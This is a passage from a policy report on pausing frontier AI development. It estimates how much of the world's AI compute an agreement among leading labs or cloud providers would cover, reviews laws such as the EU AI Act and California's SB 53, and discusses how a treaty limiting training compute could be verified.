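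The pauses were also too short to show up in these measures. At about one ECI point a month, a six-week stop to all of OpenAI's progress would have set it back 1.5 points, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 runs from 155 to 166. And a pause in training doesn't stop all progress, because most R&D compute goes to experiments, which can continue. When Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay to one pre-training run while other research went on, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. In the same modelling, requiring a lab to wait 14 days before using each new AI model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

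OpenAI's pauses couldn't show whether followers advance without a leader, because Anthropic and Google kept releasing models for them to copy. Testing this would require all the leaders to stop releasing new models for longer than the followers' lag, so for at least half a year and probably closer to a year.

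## How much of the world an agreement among a few firms or cloud providers would cover

A halt agreed by OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind would cover between a third and five sixths of frontier AI, depending on how one measures it. On 12 September 2026, the heads of all four companies publicly agreed that frontier development should slow down, though none proposed a halt. Amodei published his essay on pacing that morning, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

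### Three measures of coverage

An agreement's share of compute is the fraction of the world's AI chips that its member companies use or own. The four labs used about 5.1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, or 32%.

The four labs trained five of the six frontier models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, counting as frontier any model within a factor of ten of the largest.

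Eight companies can now train a model at 10^26 FLOP, the bar for counting as a capable actor. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Alibaba have enough chips of their own, though Alibaba only narrowly, while OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance depend on rented chips. An agreement among the four labs would cover half of the eight.

| Companies that agree to stop | Share of compute | Share of frontier models | Share of capable actors | Largest capable actor outside |
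|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 28% (used) | 4 of 6 | 3 of 8 | Meta |
| Those three and SpaceXAI | 32% (used) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 8 | Meta |
| Those four and Meta | 38% (used) | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 | Microsoft |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% (owned) | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | OpenAI |

The hyperscalers in the last row own by far the most compute, but their agreement would leave out OpenAI, which used more compute than any other lab. Much of the hyperscalers' compute serves advertising, search and cloud customers. The count of models includes only past models, so it reaches 100% in the third row even though Microsoft, which had no model on the list, could keep training frontier AI. The count of actors avoids both problems, but it gives Alibaba the same weight as Google and depends on grades that could be wrong.

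### Why the largest outsider matters most

The speed of AI progress after a halt would depend mostly on the strongest developer still working, and none of the three shares measures how strong that developer would be.

Hyperscalers owned 14.2 million, or 71%, of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which derived the share from chip sales and analysts' estimates. The remaining 5.8 million would make about nine fleets of the size SpaceXAI used. If one company held all 5.8 million and research speed grew with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate roughly implies, it would do research about three times as fast as SpaceXAI. If nine companies each held a ninth, none would be much faster than SpaceXAI, though they could copy from one another.

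No single owner has anything like 5.8 million:

- Over 3 million belong to the owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other", mostly dozens of small cloud companies.
- Chinese companies own about 1 million. Epoch AI puts their share at just over 5% of the world total, without smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.
- CoreWeave owns about 850,000, but it has no frontier model team and rents its chips out.
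- SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites held about 550,000, according to Epoch AI.

Of the remaining companies, only SpaceXAI is known to have both a frontier team and several hundred thousand chips of its own. That reduces the nine fleets to one, plus whatever chips Alibaba and ByteDance can obtain.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading labs, don't appear among these owners because they rent their compute. If the five hyperscalers stopped only their own training, both labs would carry on. If the hyperscalers also refused to let tenants train, both labs could lose much of their supply, though OpenAI would still have CoreWeave, and Anthropic would still have SpaceX, which seems to receive about half of Anthropic's compute spending.

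The number of developers outside the agreement still matters for other reasons. Nine small developers would be harder to bring in later than one large one, and there would be more chances that one of them is careless. But a single large developer would be more dangerous if it refused to join.

A different company can also quickly become the largest outside the agreement. Air Street Press found this summer that just under 5% of the Nvidia Grace-Blackwell systems it tracks were deployed and roughly 80% were only announced. Humain, in Saudi Arabia, has the biggest announced program, with up to 600,000 GB300 chips, equal to 1.5 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. American licences so far allow it about 6% of that. If Humain received the rest, it would go from having very few chips to having more than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

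### Binding the developers or binding the clouds

An agreement among developers binds the companies that use the chips. Amodei proposes reaching one in three steps:

1. Each company lets embedded outside evaluators check its commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
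3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step runs into antitrust law, which competitors may break by agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argues that safety talks can go ahead under other arrangements. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as further obstacles. Each obstacle makes it more likely that an agreement would start with few members.

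Duties on cloud providers work on the owners instead. The usual proposal borrows from banks, which must know who their customers are:

1. Before renting out a large number of chips, the provider verifies the customer's identity and ultimate parent company.
2. It keeps track of how many chips the customer uses and for how long.
3. If the total could amount to a frontier-scale run, it reports the customer to the government.
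4. The government can then ask questions or order the provider to cut the customer off.

The difficulty is in the third step. A provider can easily see chip-hours, but it can't easily see what the chips are doing. To be sure of reporting every run of 10^26 FLOP, it would have to assume that the customer uses each chip at full speed. For H100s that gives

10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours.

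A customer using 13,000 H100s reaches that total in 90 days, whereas a real training run at 35% utilisation needs 37,000 to reach it in the same time. The reports would therefore include many customers who only run finished models, and someone would have to look more closely at each. A customer may also split its work among several providers, so they would all have to send their reports to one place for anyone to see the total.

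The United States has tried parts of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that American clouds verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large models, but it didn't finish the rule before Biden left office. The remote-access rule of November 2026 goes furthest because it requires a licence rather than a report, but it covers only customers with Chinese parent companies.

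Duties on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would cover companies that own about 11.9 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of the world total. These companies rent out only part of that compute, about half in Google's case.

| Actor | Covered by a pact of the five leading labs | Covered by duties on the four big American clouds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Mostly |
| Anthropic | Yes | About half, since SpaceX supplies much of its compute |
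| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Yes | No, except for chips they rent |
| Microsoft, Amazon | No | Only their customers, not their own training |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Yes, where it rents from Google |
| ByteDance | No | Only abroad, such as Oracle's cluster in Malaysia |
| Moonshot, MiniMax | No | Hardly, since much of their compute comes from Alibaba |
| Alibaba, Huawei | No | No |
| Mistral | No | Not for its own chips |
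| States with their own supercomputers | No | No |

Within the United States, an agreement among developers and checks on cloud providers would fill each other's gaps fairly well. Companies that own their chips would have to sign as developers, and the young labs would come under the cloud checks. SpaceX and CoreWeave would have to count as cloud providers. Otherwise, Anthropic and Reflection AI could train at SpaceX, and OpenAI at CoreWeave, without a report. Microsoft and Amazon would also have to sign as developers.

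Even an agreement that included both the leading firms and the large cloud providers would miss Chinese developers using Chinese chips, and many smaller clouds. According to CoreWeave's figures, the next 15 specialist clouds average fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each. A threshold of 37,000 chips for one customer would cover any of them that gave most of its fleet to one developer. Projects that pool volunteers' machines over the internet would fall outside the agreement, but so far they have trained nothing larger than 1/200 of the bar for frontier training.

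### Which developers the existing rules reach

The laws in force set their thresholds in FLOP and mostly require disclosure. None of them caps the size of a training run.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

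The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. That should include all eight companies able to train at the bar if they sell their largest models in Europe. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is right at the threshold, because its pre-training alone took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and further training adds to the total. But the Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, or to systems used only for defence or national security. It therefore wouldn't cover a company that kept its model out of Europe, or most state projects.

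California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers once they start training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. On public estimates, Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance have not yet trained a model this large, so the law doesn't clearly cover them, even though they could start at any time. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product in 2025, would probably fall below the revenue threshold. A state law also can't bind the federal government.

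Voluntary schemes are uneven in a different way:

| Rule or scheme | Whom it reaches | Who of the eight is left out | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Any that stays off that market | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance, until they start such a run | No |
| Safety chapter of the EU's code of practice | Companies that had signed by August 2025 | Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance | In principle |
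| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Six American companies in 2025 | SpaceXAI, Alibaba, ByteDance | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 20 companies | Alibaba, ByteDance | In principle |

The Seoul commitments have the widest membership, including Amazon, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, MiniMax and the Emirati institute that made Falcon. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below limits the company had set. Similarly, signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Because every company sets its own limits and judges its own compliance, neither promise is likely to bind all its signatories at the same time. Anthropic has since withdrawn a similar promise. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Huawei, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines never joined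 the Seoul commitments.

Over four years, Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory model registration and testing, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the most extensive in the world. It covers companies that American and European rules miss, so together the rules reach nearly everyone who sells a large model to the public. However, registering a model that is about to go on sale is very different from checking whether anyone is training one.

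### What a verified slowdown would have to count

In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only if China took part and other parties could verify it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had argued that the two governments should use their September meeting to gain time for safety work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that verification is already practical, with inspectors working beside staff at labs and data centers.

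IFP, another think tank, is more cautious. It recommends that the United States first set up a consortium to test verification technology, build a data center that outsiders can fully verify, and improve government records of where American chips are sold. It would also use the existing dialogue with China to prepare joint measures. Starting with the tools seems sensible, because nobody has yet verified a large AI data center whose owner was determined to cheat.

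The most detailed proposal is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt lasting until superintelligent AI can be built safely. Its draft treaty starts with the United States and China, each with a veto, and sets these limits:

| Activity | Limit in the draft | Compared with the 10^26 bar |
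|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | 1/100 |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | 1/1,000 |
| Training that needs approval from both countries' inspectors | Above 10^22 FLOP | 1/10,000 |
| Chip clusters outside monitored sites | At most 16 H100-equivalents | 1/6,000 of the fleet an actor needs |

The limits are so low partly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a cap that is safe today would later be too high. They would restrict research for the same reason. The agreement would also cover a lot of harmless work. Thomson Reuters' legal and tax model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, nearly five times the limit, and would need one of the draft's exceptions for activities judged safe.

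The compute threshold largely determines whether inspectors must find hundreds of sites or thousands. About 12 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were at sites missing from Epoch AI's data center table. Those chips could have filled at most about 320 sites of 37,000 chips each, enough for a 90-day run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 370 chips, and the same 12 million could have filled up to about 32,000 sites of that size. The real numbers must be much lower, since many chips are in bigger or smaller clusters.

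Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would begin monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Each country would have 120 days to submit a full register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available, and would update it every 90 days. Finding the smallest clusters might take until the second year. Most chips are in a few big sites, so the register would cover most of the compute long before it included most of the clusters.

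Listing the sites isn't enough, because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. A training run on 100,000 H100s at 30% utilisation would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it, so the draft gives inspectors continuous access until reliable on-chip monitoring exists.

A register organised by territory would also miss chips in countries that had not signed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. If only the United States and China signed, neither would have to declare chips in Malaysia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* places about 10% of the performance in its catalogue outside both countries in 2025. If the same share applied to all operating compute, it would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents, sixteen times what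 one actor needs. The owners would mostly be American clouds and companies without a frontier team. Their chips would matter only if a company able to train frontier AI could still rent them, so the agreement would have to cover companies' activities abroad as well as chips in the signatory countries.

The draft would deny chips to countries that don't sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The first figure fits the measured gap of four to eight months between leading closed models and the best open-weight ones. The second is close to the one to two years that Mistral or South Korea would need to reach the bar. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. If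 so, covering American companies might be nearly enough. The claim holds if a frontier model means the best in the world, but probably not if it means one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which Alibaba could just about manage.

No register would settle the count completely. One actor could reach the bar with only 0.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 or, at the current growth rate, about 0.25% of those running by the end of 2026. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is far larger, since the high end of Epoch AI's range for China exceeds the low end by twice SpaceXAI's fleet. Most smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and a large site needs power lines, cooling and hundreds of staff, which satellites and whistleblowers can reveal. Inspectors could be fairly confident that no one was secretly running a site the size of Colossus 2, but much less confident about 37,000 chips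 in an ordinary-looking data center.
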